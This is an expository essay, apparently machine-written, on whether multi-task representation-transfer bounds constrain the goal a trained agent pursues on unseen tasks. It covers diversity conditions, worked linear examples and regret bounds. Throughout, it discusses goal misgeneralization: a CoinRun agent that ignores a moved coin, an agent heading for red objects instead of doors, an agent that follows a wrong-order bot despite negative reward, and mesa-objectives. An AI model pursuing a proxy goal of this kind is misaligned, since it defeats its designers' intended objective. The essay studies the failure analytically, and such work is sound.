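# Whether Representation-Transfer Bounds Constrain the Objective an Agent Pursues on Unseen Tasks

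## Shared representations, task heads and the goals of trained agents

Multi-task representation learning is a machine learning method in which one model learns many tasks at once and uses the same internal features for all of them. A feature is a number that the model computes from its raw input, such as how round the main object in a photograph is or how far to the left it lies. Each task then needs only a small function of its own to turn the features into an answer. For a new task, the learner keeps the features and learns only a new small function, which can take far fewer examples than starting from nothing. Theorists have worked on this since at least 2000. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) proved a general bound on the learner's error on the new task, provided the training tasks are diverse enough.

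A firm trains a robot arm on two hundred sorting tasks, such as putting red parts in the left bin or heavy parts in the right bin. The arm's features capture colour, weight, shape and position. The firm then gives it a new sorting task. A bound of this kind implies that the arm could learn the new rule from a modest number of labelled examples, but the firm supplies none. The arm starts sorting anyway, by whatever rule it acquired in training. Does a theorem about the quality of the arm's features also limit what that rule can be?

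Developers of agents built on large language models face the same situation on a larger scale. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate these agents on tasks similar to the training tasks, so it is unclear how well they transfer to unseen environments. Transfer can go wrong through goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one way models acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

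### The multi-task model and its two phases

Tripuraneni and colleagues model the correct answer for task j as f_j(h(x)), up to noise, where x is the input, h is the representation that turns the input into features, and f_j is the task head, a small function specific to task j. For example, h might map an image's 4,096 pixel values to ten features, and each head would then map those ten features to one number. All tasks share h and the distribution of inputs. In the sorting example, the same mix of parts comes down the belt in every task, and only the sorting rule changes.

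Learning has two phases. In the training phase the learner has t tasks with n labelled examples each, and it picks one representation and t heads that together give the smallest average loss over all nt examples:

minimize over h, f_1, …, f_t: (1/nt) · Σ_j Σ_i loss( f_j(h(x_ji)), y_ji )

In the test phase, the learner receives a new task, task 0, with m new labelled examples. It keeps the representation fixed and picks the head f_0 with the smallest average loss on those examples. We call this step refitting. Engineers do something very similar when they take an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrain only its last layers for a new purpose.

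Without the m examples, an agent cannot refit a head for task 0. Training leaves heads only for tasks 1 to t. Many agents instead have a single network for all their tasks, and its last layers serve as the head. Either way, an agent that has to act must use a carried-over head or policy, meaning one it already has from training.

The theory measures success by excess risk. A predictor's risk is its expected loss on a fresh example, and its excess risk is how far this exceeds the risk of the best predictor for the task. If noisy labels make even the best sorting rule wrong on 5% of parts, a learned rule that is wrong on 8% has an excess risk of 3 percentage points. For a new task, Tripuraneni and colleagues define excess risk for the learned representation together with the refitted head, so it is not a property of the representation alone.

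### Policies, returns and regret

An agent acts over many steps, and its actions change what it sees next. Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 0.9 probability of jumping at a ledge. A reward function assigns a number to each step. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to get to a coin, the reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a coin reached after 50 steps adds 10 × 0.99^50, or about 6.05, to the return.

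Regret is the counterpart for policies of a predictor's excess risk. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a policy's regret on a level (one layout of the environment) as the best policy's expected return on that level minus the policy's own. If the best policy gets the coin after 50 steps, a policy that takes 100 has a return of about 3.66 and a regret of about 2.39. A policy that never touches the coin has a regret of 6.05.

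The two bodies of work differ in what makes a task new. In the multi-task model above, the distribution of inputs stays the same and the correct head changes. When someone moves the coin in CoinRun, the rule for earning reward stays the same and the inputs change. Both cases can be modelled as a contextual Markov decision process, the formalism of *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which a context drawn at the start of each episode defines the task. But a theorem about a change of head does not automatically apply to a change of layout.

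### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

CoinRun is also the standard example of the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

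"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent trained on a reward R gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′. The paper makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing how probable the agent's path through the environment is under two explanations. The first assumes an agent pursuing some reward function, and averages over a prior on reward functions. The second assumes a device, a policy with no aim, and averages over a prior on devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

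Langosco and colleagues checked this in a small gridworld where they could compute both probabilities. They found a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.0674 for one that got stuck when its starting position moved. However, a policy that found the goal wherever it lay also scored 0.9999, so the comparison only separates competent behaviour from broken behaviour. Only the "low reward" clause distinguishes the wrong goal from the right one, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". A theorem that caps regret at some number would therefore rule out goal misgeneralization only relative to a threshold that somebody has to choose.

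*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that applies to any learning system. Its examples meet three conditions. The model behaves well in training but badly zero-shot in deployment, that is, without further tuning. It visibly keeps its capabilities. It also scores near-optimally in deployment on some non-trivial task, so an observer can attribute a goal to it. Unlike the definition used by Langosco and colleagues, this one also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If the CoinRun agent could not have reached the moved coin at all, that would count as a failure of capability.

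"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if quick tuning, such as fine-tuning on a small amount of data, is enough to make it perform the task well, relative to learning the task from scratch. A goal, by contrast, is something the model's behaviour achieves without tuning. Refitting a head on a few labelled examples is a form of quick tuning, so a few-shot transfer bound is, in these terms, a result about capability. Capability is one of the requirements for goal misgeneralization, so a model could satisfy the bound comfortably and still be a clear case of it.

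Abdel Sadek and colleagues add two terms for how the failure arises. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. In CoinRun, "reach the right-hand end" is a proxy goal for "get the coin". A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret above a chosen constant on the intended goal. A level with the coin on a ledge halfway along is distinguishing, because a policy can be optimal for reaching the end and still miss the coin. This can't happen when the coin is at the far end, since running there also collects it.

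### Three meanings of "the objective"

People use "the agent's objective" for at least three things, and the question about the robot arm has a different answer for each.

The training reward is the function the training algorithm uses to score behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls it the base objective. The behavioural objective is a reward function under which the agent's observed behaviour is near-optimal. The paper describes it as what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A network may also have an internal goal, which the paper calls a "mesa-objective". This is a criterion represented inside the network that the network uses to search among possible outputs.

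Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, and the training reward pays 1 for reaching a door. When it later encounters blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may reliably head for the red objects. Its behavioural objective is then "reach something red". This behaviour does not establish whether the network contains an internal goal of that kind. The network may be searching through plans for one that ends at something red, or it may be running a collection of reflexes that happen to lead there. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, that of behaving like a bottle cap, though it runs no optimization.

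Language-model agents raise the same difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, which it did every time. Without the door, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent's success with the door in place was equally consistent with "reach the goal" and "collect the key, then reach the goal". The paper conjectures that associations from training, such as the one between keys and progress in games, compete with the goal in the prompt. The behaviour alone does not establish this hypothesis about the network's internals.

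From here on, "objective" without a qualifier means the behavioural objective, because a theorem about loss or return can constrain it. If a policy has small regret on a new task under the intended reward, then that reward is by definition one of its behavioural objectives there. The training reward needs no bound because designers choose it. Such a theorem cannot bound an internal goal, because two networks that give the same outputs on every input have the same risk and regret everywhere, whatever happens inside them.

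One drawback of this choice is that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a permeable end wall to tell "move right" from "move to the wall". Shah and colleagues also define goals relative to a setting, so the same network can have one objective in training and a different one on a new task. Both definitions of goal misgeneralization assume that the training reward is correct. Rewards that fail to capture what the designers wanted are a separate problem, known as reward misspecification.

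### How information about a new task can arrive

The robot arm received no information about its new task. Other agents receive some, and each form of information supports a different kind of guarantee.

- Labelled data: the learner gets m pairs of inputs and correct answers from the new task and refits the head. Transfer bounds such as that of Tripuraneni and colleagues assume this.
- A reward function: in zero-shot reinforcement learning, as Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, formalize it, training prepares the agent for a whole family of rewards. At test time the agent receives one of them and must act well at once, without fine-tuning or planning. The setting assumes a reward function that is "fully specified at test time", in the words of *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025).
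- A task description: a vector of attributes or an instruction names the task. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) equates describing a task with giving its reward function, but an ordinary instruction says much less than that, and the agent has to connect the words to outcomes.
- Examples in the context: the network's weights stay fixed, and its input includes a record of the new task, such as past actions and rewards or a demonstration. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks in this way. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, insist that merely conditioning on a prompt is not enough; the context must carry evidence from which the model can improve its later decisions.
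- Nothing: the agent meets the new task with its carried-over policy and the current observations. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define their field by this restriction, which excludes any extra training in the test environments and any data from them. The CoinRun agent was in this position.

"Zero-shot" can therefore mean different things. In the work that Di Ventura and colleagues survey, the agent is told exactly which reward to maximize, whereas in the work that Kirk and colleagues survey, it may get no indication that anything about the task has changed. The forms also overlap. One method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe encodes a reward function from a sample of states and their rewards, which is close to labelled data.

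An agent can also receive information that does not change its behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated more and more negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward.

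## What a representation-transfer bound proves and where it uses target labels

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove one theorem about the training phase and one about the test phase, then use a diversity condition to combine them into a third. The test-phase theorem explicitly uses the m labelled examples from the new task. The diversity condition also relies on knowledge of the new task, but less visibly.

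### Comparing two representations

Nobody observes the true features. The training data contain only inputs and answers, so the learner can judge a representation only by how well heads predict from it. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore compare a learned representation h′ with the true one, h, in terms of loss. For each training task j they take the best head available for h′ and work out how far its expected loss exceeds that of the true predictor f_j(h(x)). The average over the t training tasks is the task-averaged representation difference (Definition 1 in their paper):

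d_avg(h′; h) = (1/t) · Σ_j inf_f′ E[ loss( f′(h′(x)), y ) − loss( f_j(h(x)), y ) ]

Here "inf" means infimum, the lowest value that heads f′ in the permitted class F can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. Each task has its own f′.

The worst-case representation difference (Definition 2) applies the same idea to new tasks. F_0 is the set of heads that a new task might have, and "sup", or supremum, stands for the highest value over that set:

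d_worst(h′; h) = sup_f_0 inf_f′ E[ loss( f′(h′(x)), y ) − loss( f_0(h(x)), y ) ]

Suppose the parts on the robot arm's belt have two true features, weight and size. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix is the identity. In each task, the correct score for a part is a weighted sum of the two features, and the arm puts parts with a positive score in the right-hand bin. One training task scores parts by weight, so its head is (1, 0), and the other scores them by size, so its head is (0, 1). The loss is squared error.

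A faulty representation might keep weight and lose size. Its best head then has no excess risk on the weight task, but on the size task it can do no better than predict 0, which gives an excess risk of 1, the variance of size. So d_avg is 0.5. If F_0 contains every head of length 1, the worst new task for this representation depends on size alone, and d_worst is 1. Both definitions measure what information the features carry, whatever their arrangement. A representation that only swaps the two features therefore scores 0 on both, because a head can swap its coefficients to match.

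### Task diversity

The training heads are (ν, ε)-diverse over F_0 (Definition 3) if every representation h′ that the learner might choose satisfies

d_worst(h′; h) ≤ d_avg(h′; h)/ν + ε

A representation that does well on the average training task then cannot do badly on any new task in F_0, provided that the new task gets its best head. In the sorting example, ν is 1/2 and ε is 0, because the faulty representation had a d_avg of 0.5 and a d_worst of 1, and no other representation has a larger ratio of d_worst to d_avg. If both training tasks had scored by weight, the faulty representation would have had a d_avg of 0 but the same d_worst, and no positive ν could have satisfied the condition with ε below 1. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that when no training task uses some component of the features, the learner cannot tell the true component from a spurious one.

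Each linear training head can be written as a vector α_j with one weight per feature. For logistic regression and for neural networks with linear heads, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the diversity parameter ν is at least a constant times the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices α_j·α_jᵀ. This eigenvalue is above 0 exactly when the training heads span the feature space, meaning that every direction in it matters to some training task. If all heads have length 1, the eigenvalues for r features add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/r. The weight and size heads reach that limit for r = 2, so no pair of unit heads is more diverse. Two heads that point 10 degrees apart also span the plane, but their smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0076. The error on a new task could then be about 130 times the average training error, compared with at most twice for the weight and size heads.

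The remainder ε allows for new tasks slightly outside what the training tasks cover. In one of the paper's examples, there is a single feature, and a head can be any increasing or decreasing curve that is not too steep. The new task's curve can then be any such curve that stays within ε of a weighted average of the training curves at every point.

Diversity can require a very large number of training tasks when heads are not linear. In *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, Xu and Tewari (2021) consider a finite set of arbitrarily different heads. The new task must then coincide with one of the training tasks, so there must be at least as many training tasks as heads. For heads that are one-layer neural networks with ReLU activation, they prove that the number of training tasks must grow at least in proportion to 2 to the power of the number of features. With 30 features,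 that is on the order of a billion tasks. They also prove that the new task can use a multi-layer network as its head if the training tasks are diverse and use linear heads.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 bounds d_avg for the representation ĥ that the learner picks, together with heads, by minimizing loss on the nt training examples. The true representation and heads are among the options, so the learner's choice has a training loss no higher than theirs. With enough data, training loss is close to expected loss for all options at once, so the expected loss of the learner's choice is also close to that of the true representation and heads. The amount of data needed depends on the Gaussian complexity of the options, which measures how strongly some function among them can correlate with random noise.

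Theorem 2 covers the test phase. Let R(f, h) be the expected loss on the new task of head f on representation h. Let f̂_0 be the head that the learner refits on m examples, f̃_0 the head with the lowest expected loss on top of ĥ, and f_0 and h the true head and representation. The excess risk then splits into two parts:

R(f̂_0, ĥ) − R(f_0, h) = [ R(f̂_0, ĥ) − R(f̃_0, ĥ) ] + [ R(f̃_0, ĥ) − R(f_0, h) ]

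The first bracket is the error added by choosing a head using only m examples, and it shrinks as m grows. The second is the error added by imperfect features, and by definition it is at most d_worst.

Theorem 3 puts the pieces together. Theorem 1 limits d_avg, diversity turns that into a limit on d_worst, and Theorem 2 adds the cost of refitting. Tripuraneni and colleagues state the result informally as an excess risk on the order of

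(1/ν) · √( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ) + √( C(F)/m )

- As before, t counts the training tasks, n the labelled examples for each, and m those from the new task.
- H is the class of representations the learner may choose from, and C(H) is its complexity. For simple classes this is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.
- F is the class of heads, and C(F) is its complexity, which is usually far smaller than C(H).
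- ν is the diversity constant. Halving it doubles the first term.

The expression leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and ε. The fraction under the first root equals C(H)/(nt) + C(F)/n. All nt training examples help to learn the representation, but only a task's own n examples help to learn its head. A learner that ignored the training tasks would have to learn both the representation and the head from the m new examples, with an excess risk on the order of √((C(H) + C(F))/m).

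Earlier bounds had a first term that shrank only as the number of tasks t grew, so more data per task did not reduce it. These bounds assumed that tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, and t tasks give limited information about that distribution, however well the learner knows each one. The diversity condition replaces this assumption, and the guarantee then covers every new task in F_0 rather than new tasks on average.

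*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves a sharper bound for squared loss and linear heads. When the representation is also linear and compresses d inputs into r features, the excess risk is on the order of σ²·( d·r/(n·t) + r/m ), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The diversity assumption is again that the training heads cover all r directions about equally. The theorem averages over new heads drawn from a distribution that doesn't strongly favour any direction. Without that averaging, the bound grows by a factor of at most r.

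Suppose an image task has 4,096 pixels and ten features, with 200 training tasks of 50,000 images each and 200 labelled images for the new task. With σ² = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the training term is about 0.004 and the refitting term is 0.05. Learning the new task from its 200 images alone would give d/m, or about 20, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Most of the remaining error comes from refitting, and more data from the training tasks would not reduce that part.

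Each training task in this example has more images than a single image has pixels, as the theorem of Du and colleagues requires, so the learner could have solved each training task separately. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, point out that this requirement is odd, because the purpose of pooling tasks is to need little data on each. They reduce the requirement to about r examples per task plus the complexity of the representation divided by the number of tasks.

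### Where target labels enter

The m labelled examples appear explicitly in the refitting term √(C(F)/m). At m = 0 this term is infinite, and refitting is meaningless because every head fits an empty sample equally well. The bound is also uninformative for small m. If losses lie between 0 and B, the excess risk can never exceed B, but the full statement of Theorem 2 includes the term 8B·√(log(2/δ)/m), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, this term alone exceeds B until m reaches 237. The constants in such theorems are loose, so refitting may work well with far fewer labels. Similarly, Du and colleagues' theorem applies only when m is well above r.

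One might hope to skip refitting and keep only the first term of the bound. The split of the excess risk still holds if a carried-over head f_c takes the place of the refitted one:

R(f_c, ĥ) − R(f_0, h) = [ R(f_c, ĥ) − R(f̃_0, ĥ) ] + [ R(f̃_0, ĥ) − R(f_0, h) ]

Diversity still limits the second bracket, but the theorems limit the first only trivially, by the loss's maximum value. The proof for a refitted head relies on that head minimizing the loss on the new task's sample. A carried-over head need not do this, because it was chosen to minimize the loss on another task's sample.

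The bound uses target labels a second time in the infimum in the definition of diversity. The head f̃_0 minimizes expected loss on the new task, so choosing it requires the full relation between the task's inputs and labels, which no finite sample contains. This is not a problem in the few-shot setting, because m examples are enough to get close to f̃_0. In the zero-shot setting, the diversity condition shows only that a good head exists, and the agent has no way to find it.

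A designer would need labeled examples from a particular new task even to check, before deployment, whether the training tasks were diverse enough for it. Zhang and colleagues propose estimating ν for a given representation by fitting a head to every task, including the new one, and comparing the remaining errors. They prove that the estimate converges to the right value when the labels are noiseless, and expect it to be biased when they are noisy.

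In all the theorems proved by Du and colleagues, the learner trains the new task's head on labelled examples of that task. They also remark that any method that limits the capacity of the representation and gets low test error on the training tasks must also get low test error on the new task. Given how the head is trained, this remark is about the representation, although on its own it sounds like a zero-shot guarantee.

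### The order of the quantifiers

The diversity condition has this logical form: for every representation h′ and every new task f_0, there exists a head f′ whose excess risk is small. The head is chosen after the task, so it may depend on it. Xu and Tewari's statement of the condition also chooses the best head after the target. A guarantee for an agent that uses a carried-over head needs a different form: for every representation h′, there exists a single head f′, chosen before the task, whose excess risk is small for every new task f_0.

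The first statement does not imply the second, just as every lock having a key does not imply that one key opens every lock. Zhang and colleagues note that their version of the condition, which lets each task have its best head, is weaker than a condition on every possible combination of heads and better suits the two-stage procedure. The stronger kind of condition could limit the error of a carried-over head, but training tasks would satisfy it far less often.

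Knowing the right head in advance does not solve the problem either. Xu and Tewari study a new task whose head is fixed and known, so there is nothing to refit, while the training tasks have unknown linear heads. Even with unlimited noise-free training data, the learner cannot tell the true representation from a rotated copy, because rotating the heads to match gives the same predictions on every training task. If the learner picks a rotated copy, the known head combines the wrong features, so no finite constant can relate the error on the new task to the training error.

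The same thing can happen to the sorting arm. Suppose training gives it the features (size, −weight) instead of (weight, size). The training heads (0, −1) and (1, 0) reproduce both training tasks exactly. An engineer then specifies the new task as "weight minus size" and installs the head (1, −1)/√2, which would be right for the true features. On the arm's own features, this head computes (size + weight)/√2, and its excess risk is 2. Refitting the head would have corrected for the rotation without anyone noticing it.

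### A worked example with two features

Suppose now that the arm has learned the true features exactly, so that representation error is 0. Its training tasks were weight and size, the most diverse pair. The new task has the head (1, −1)/√2, which gives high scores to parts that are heavy for their size. Because the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, a head a has an excess risk equal to the squared distance between a and the correct head. (Du and colleagues put a factor of ½ in their loss, which would halve every figure here.)

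With a noise variance of 1 and 200 labelled parts, least squares has an excess risk of about r/m = 2/200, or 0.01. The carried-over heads have much higher excess risk. For the weight head, the squared distance is (1 − 0.707)² + 0.707², or about 0.59.

| Head used on the new task | Labels from the new task | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted | 200 | about 0.01 |
| Weight, (1, 0) | none | 0.59 |
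| Size, (0, 1) | none | 3.41 |
| Average of the two heads, (½, ½) | none | 1.50 |
| Zero: the same score for every part | none | 1.00 |

Only the weight head does better than ignoring the parts. Choosing it over the other head for the arm would require information about the new task.

If the features have a Gaussian distribution, these errors can be converted into sorting mistakes. The share of parts that a head puts in the wrong bin is the angle between it and the correct head, divided by 180 degrees. The weight head is 45 degrees off and misplaces 25% of parts. The size head is 135 degrees off and misplaces 75%, even though an arm that carries it over has perfect features and sorts smoothly and consistently by size. The average head misplaces half, the same as chance, and the refitted head misplaces about 2%.

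In this example, for every new unit head there is a head with an excess risk of 0, namely that head itself. If the quantifiers are swapped, one head has to serve every new unit head, and its worst-case excess risk is (1 + its length)², because some new head points the opposite way. The zero head, which makes no use of the features, minimizes this at 1, so the swap raises the guaranteed excess risk from 0 to 1. Averaging over new tasks does not help, because if new heads point in all directions equally often, the average excess risk is 1 plus the squared length of the head in use, and the zero head is again the best choice.

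With 1,000 training heads spaced evenly around the circle, one of them lies within 0.2 degrees of any new head and has an excess risk of at most 0.00001 on the new task. The arm then already has an excellent head for that task, but it still has to pick it out of the 1,000. The training data don't determine which head is right, because a new task with the head (−1, 1)/√2 would fit the same training history and require the opposite score on every part.

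The diversity constant ν is 1/2 for both the 1,000 heads and the original two, because the average of the matrices α_j·α_jᵀ is half the identity in both cases. So ν does not measure how close the nearest carried-over head is to a new task. It also does not depend on the signs of the heads. If the second training task had rewarded small parts instead of large ones, its head would have been (0, −1) and ν would still have been 1/2, but the carried-over size head would have had an excess risk of 0.59 instead of 3.41. To predict what the arm will do without labels, a designer needs to know which way the training heads point, which cannot be determined from ν.

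### Shared inputs, a correct model and an exact minimum

Like Tripuraneni and colleagues, Du and colleagues assume one input distribution for all tasks when the representation is nonlinear. In their example, every task uses the ImageNet photographs, and each task is to decide whether a photograph belongs to a particular class. For linear representations, they allow the input distributions to differ, as long as the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new inputs vary. The risk then grows as this coverage gets worse.

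Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear representations with different input distributions. In their version, 1/ν is the product of two numbers, one measuring how well the training heads cover the new head and the other how well the training inputs cover the new inputs. If the new task's inputs never occur in training, the training error is generally uninformative about the new task, even when all the heads are identical. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position when the coin moved, and more varied heads would not have fixed the problem.

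An agent's actions influence its inputs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose next state is a multiple of its current state plus noise. In one dimension, with a noise variance of 1, the state's long-run variance is 1.33 if the multiple is 0.5 and 5.26 if it is 0.9. Two controllers that produce these multiples receive differently distributed inputs even though the machine and the noise are the same. Different agents would therefore rarely share an input distribution.

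The second assumption is realizability, which means that the true representation belongs to H and the true heads of all tasks, including the new one, belong to F. Theorem 1 needs this to show that the learner's training loss is no higher than that of the true representation and heads. If the new sorting task depended on the sound a part makes when tapped, and the arm had no microphone, no head on any of its features would be correct. Zhang and colleagues add that, for single-number outputs, the new head must be a weighted sum of the training heads. Otherwise the new task may depend entirely on a direction in feature space that the training data give no information about.

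The theorems also assume that the learner finds the representation and heads with the smallest possible training loss. Nobody can guarantee this for neural networks, which are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor gap because engineers can often get the training loss close to its minimum, and any excess loss adds to the bound. Xu and Tewari ran simulations with deep networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and found that the qualitative predictions of their theory still held.

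### From prediction error to regret

All these theorems bound a prediction loss, while goal misgeneralization concerns return. To connect the two, suppose the head predicts action values and the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest predicted value in each state. The value Q(s, a) of an action a in state s is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards.

By a standard inequality, if the predicted value of every action in every state is within ε of the true value, the greedy policy's regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. (This ε is an error in action values, unrelated to the ε of the diversity condition.) To prove this, let a* be the best action in some state and a the one the agent takes. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, so the predicted value of a is at least as high as that of a*. Each prediction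 is off by at most ε, so the true value of a is at most 2ε below that of a*. The agent may lose this much at every step, and each successive loss is discounted by another factor of γ, so the total is at most 2ε·(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so an error of 0.03 in every action value allows a regret of up to 6. That is almost the whole discounted value of a CoinRun coin reached after 50 steps. The inequality describes the worst case, and actual losses are often much smaller.

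The larger difficulty is the word "every", because excess risk is an average over the input distribution, and a small average allows large errors on a few inputs. Suppose the arm can put a part down in any of 10,000 positions, with true values from 0 to 5. Its predictions are exact except at one position, which is worth 0 but has a predicted value of 10. Averaged over positions, the squared error is 100/10,000, or 0.01, as small as the refitted head's excess risk in the example above. The greedy arm chooses the bad position every time and loses 5 on each part. Acting greedily makes such errors matter more because it favours actions whose values the head overestimates.

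An additional assumption can narrow this gap. If neither the greedy policy nor the best policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as it occurs in the data behind the bound, then the average squared error along each policy's paths is at most C times the average in the data. In the sorting example, C would have to be 10,000 because the arm puts every part in a position that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. The diversity condition does not provide a useful C because it compares heads under one fixed distribution of inputs.

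Action values are also harder to label than photographs. A person can label a photograph by looking at it, but the value of an action depends on everything the agent does afterwards, and observed returns reflect the agent's current policy, which may be far from the best one. To get even m noisy labels for a new task, somebody has to specify its reward and then either run episodes or compute the values from a model of the environment.

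## Why the training tasks alone do not settle behaviour on a new task

At the end of the worked example, the arm had perfect features and a thousand heads, but no way to tell which head to use on the new task. More training tasks would not have helped. The argument for this applies to every learning algorithm and any amount of training data, and it has little to do with features.

### Two possible tasks and one training history

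The argument has three premises:

1. At least two new tasks are possible, and training would have gone the same way whichever of them came next.
2. The two tasks demand opposite behaviour. Every part that belongs in the right-hand bin under one belongs in the left-hand bin under the other.
3. Nothing that the arm observes when it starts work depends on which of the two tasks it faces.

The arm has the same network after training in both cases (first premise) and then receives the same inputs (third premise), so it puts each part in the same bin in both cases. Every placement that is right for one task is wrong for the other (second premise), so if the arm misplaces 10% of parts under one rule, it misplaces 90% under the other.

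The linear setting gives an exact figure. Let the new head be either a or −a, where a has length 1, and let the features again be uncorrelated with variance 1. A carried-over head w has an excess risk of ‖w − a‖² on one task and ‖w + a‖² on the other. Expanding the squares produces the terms −2w·a and +2w·a, which cancel in the average:

½·‖w − a‖² + ½·‖w + a‖² = ‖w‖² + 1

The average is lowest when w is 0, so no head has a lower average than one that scores every part 0. The same holds for nonlinear heads, with the mean square of the head's output in place of ‖w‖². Picking a head at random does not help either, because every head the arm might draw has an average of at least 1.

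A head that suits one of the tasks perfectly has an excess risk of 0 on that task and 4 on the other. Its average of 2 is twice that of the zero head. But an arm with the zero head can no longer sort, so its failure is not goal misgeneralization. An arm that still sorts consistently could have an excess risk of 4.

The two tasks need not be exact opposites. If their heads are θ degrees apart, the best single head for both is the midpoint, which has an excess risk of sin²(θ/2) on each task. For weight and size, this risk is 0.5. For any two heads up to 90 degrees apart, it equals the smallest eigenvalue that the diversity theorem uses. So within that range, increasing the angle between the heads makes the tasks more informative about the features but also raises the best single head's excess risk on each task.

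A visible change in the environment does not necessarily break the third premise. The CoinRun agent could see that the coin had moved. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would be equal on every training level, so training would be identical under both. If a new level left time for only one of these goals, the screen would still look the same under either reward. The designers know which reward they meant, but the training algorithm received only reward values consistent with both.

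None of this implies that an agent will fail on the new task. It may well carry over the right head, but then something other than the training data selected that head.

### Opposed actions in reinforcement learning

In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this argument for rewards. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns a set of tasks on which every policy, on average, earns less than the best policy for each task by at least a fixed positive amount.

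In the construction, each task has one state and lasts one step. There are M actions and M tasks, and task i pays 1 for action i and 0 for any other. The best policy for a given task therefore earns 1. Let p_i be the probability that task i comes up, and q_i the probability that the agent takes action i. The agent's expected reward is

Σ_i p_i·q_i ≤ max_i p_i

because the q_i add up to 1. The average shortfall is then at least 1 − max_i p_i. If all tasks are equally likely, that is (M − 1)/M, or 0.5 for an arm with two bins and 0.9 for an arm with ten.

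In an environment with one state, the agent has nothing to represent, so poor features cannot explain the shortfall. The bound also applies to an agent that is given the exact probability of every task, which it could not learn from any finite set of training tasks.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the standard of comparison. Supervised learning usually compares a predictor with the best single predictor for the whole distribution, whereas their proposition compares a policy with the best policy for the particular task, as regret does. Few-shot transfer bounds use the same demanding standard, but a learner can meet it because it refits on examples from the new task.

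Feedback from the new task can greatly reduce an agent's errors. Suppose that each of ten bins is equally likely to be the right one and that rewards are noise-free. An agent that sees its rewards can try the bins one by one until it finds the right one, so it misplaces an average of 4.5 parts out of 100, compared with 90 for an agent without feedback.

The algorithm that Ye and colleagues propose works similarly. During training it collects a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for nearly every task. On the new task it runs the most promising policy, compares the rewards with what that policy should earn, and discards it if they don't match. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its total regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √(C·K), where C is the smallest number of tasks that together make up nearly all the probability. An arm with a thousand heads could choose among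 them by the same kind of elimination, but only if it received rewards from the new task.

### New inputs without new labels

When the rule stays the same and the inputs change, as in CoinRun, the closest theory is domain adaptation. The learner has labelled examples from a source (the training situation) and unlabelled examples from a target (the new situation), and it must classify the target inputs. The CoinRun agent had less information than this, because it got no sample of the new levels in advance.

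Which assumptions would make success possible? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three:

- Covariate shift: any given input has the same correct label, or the same label probabilities, in source and target.
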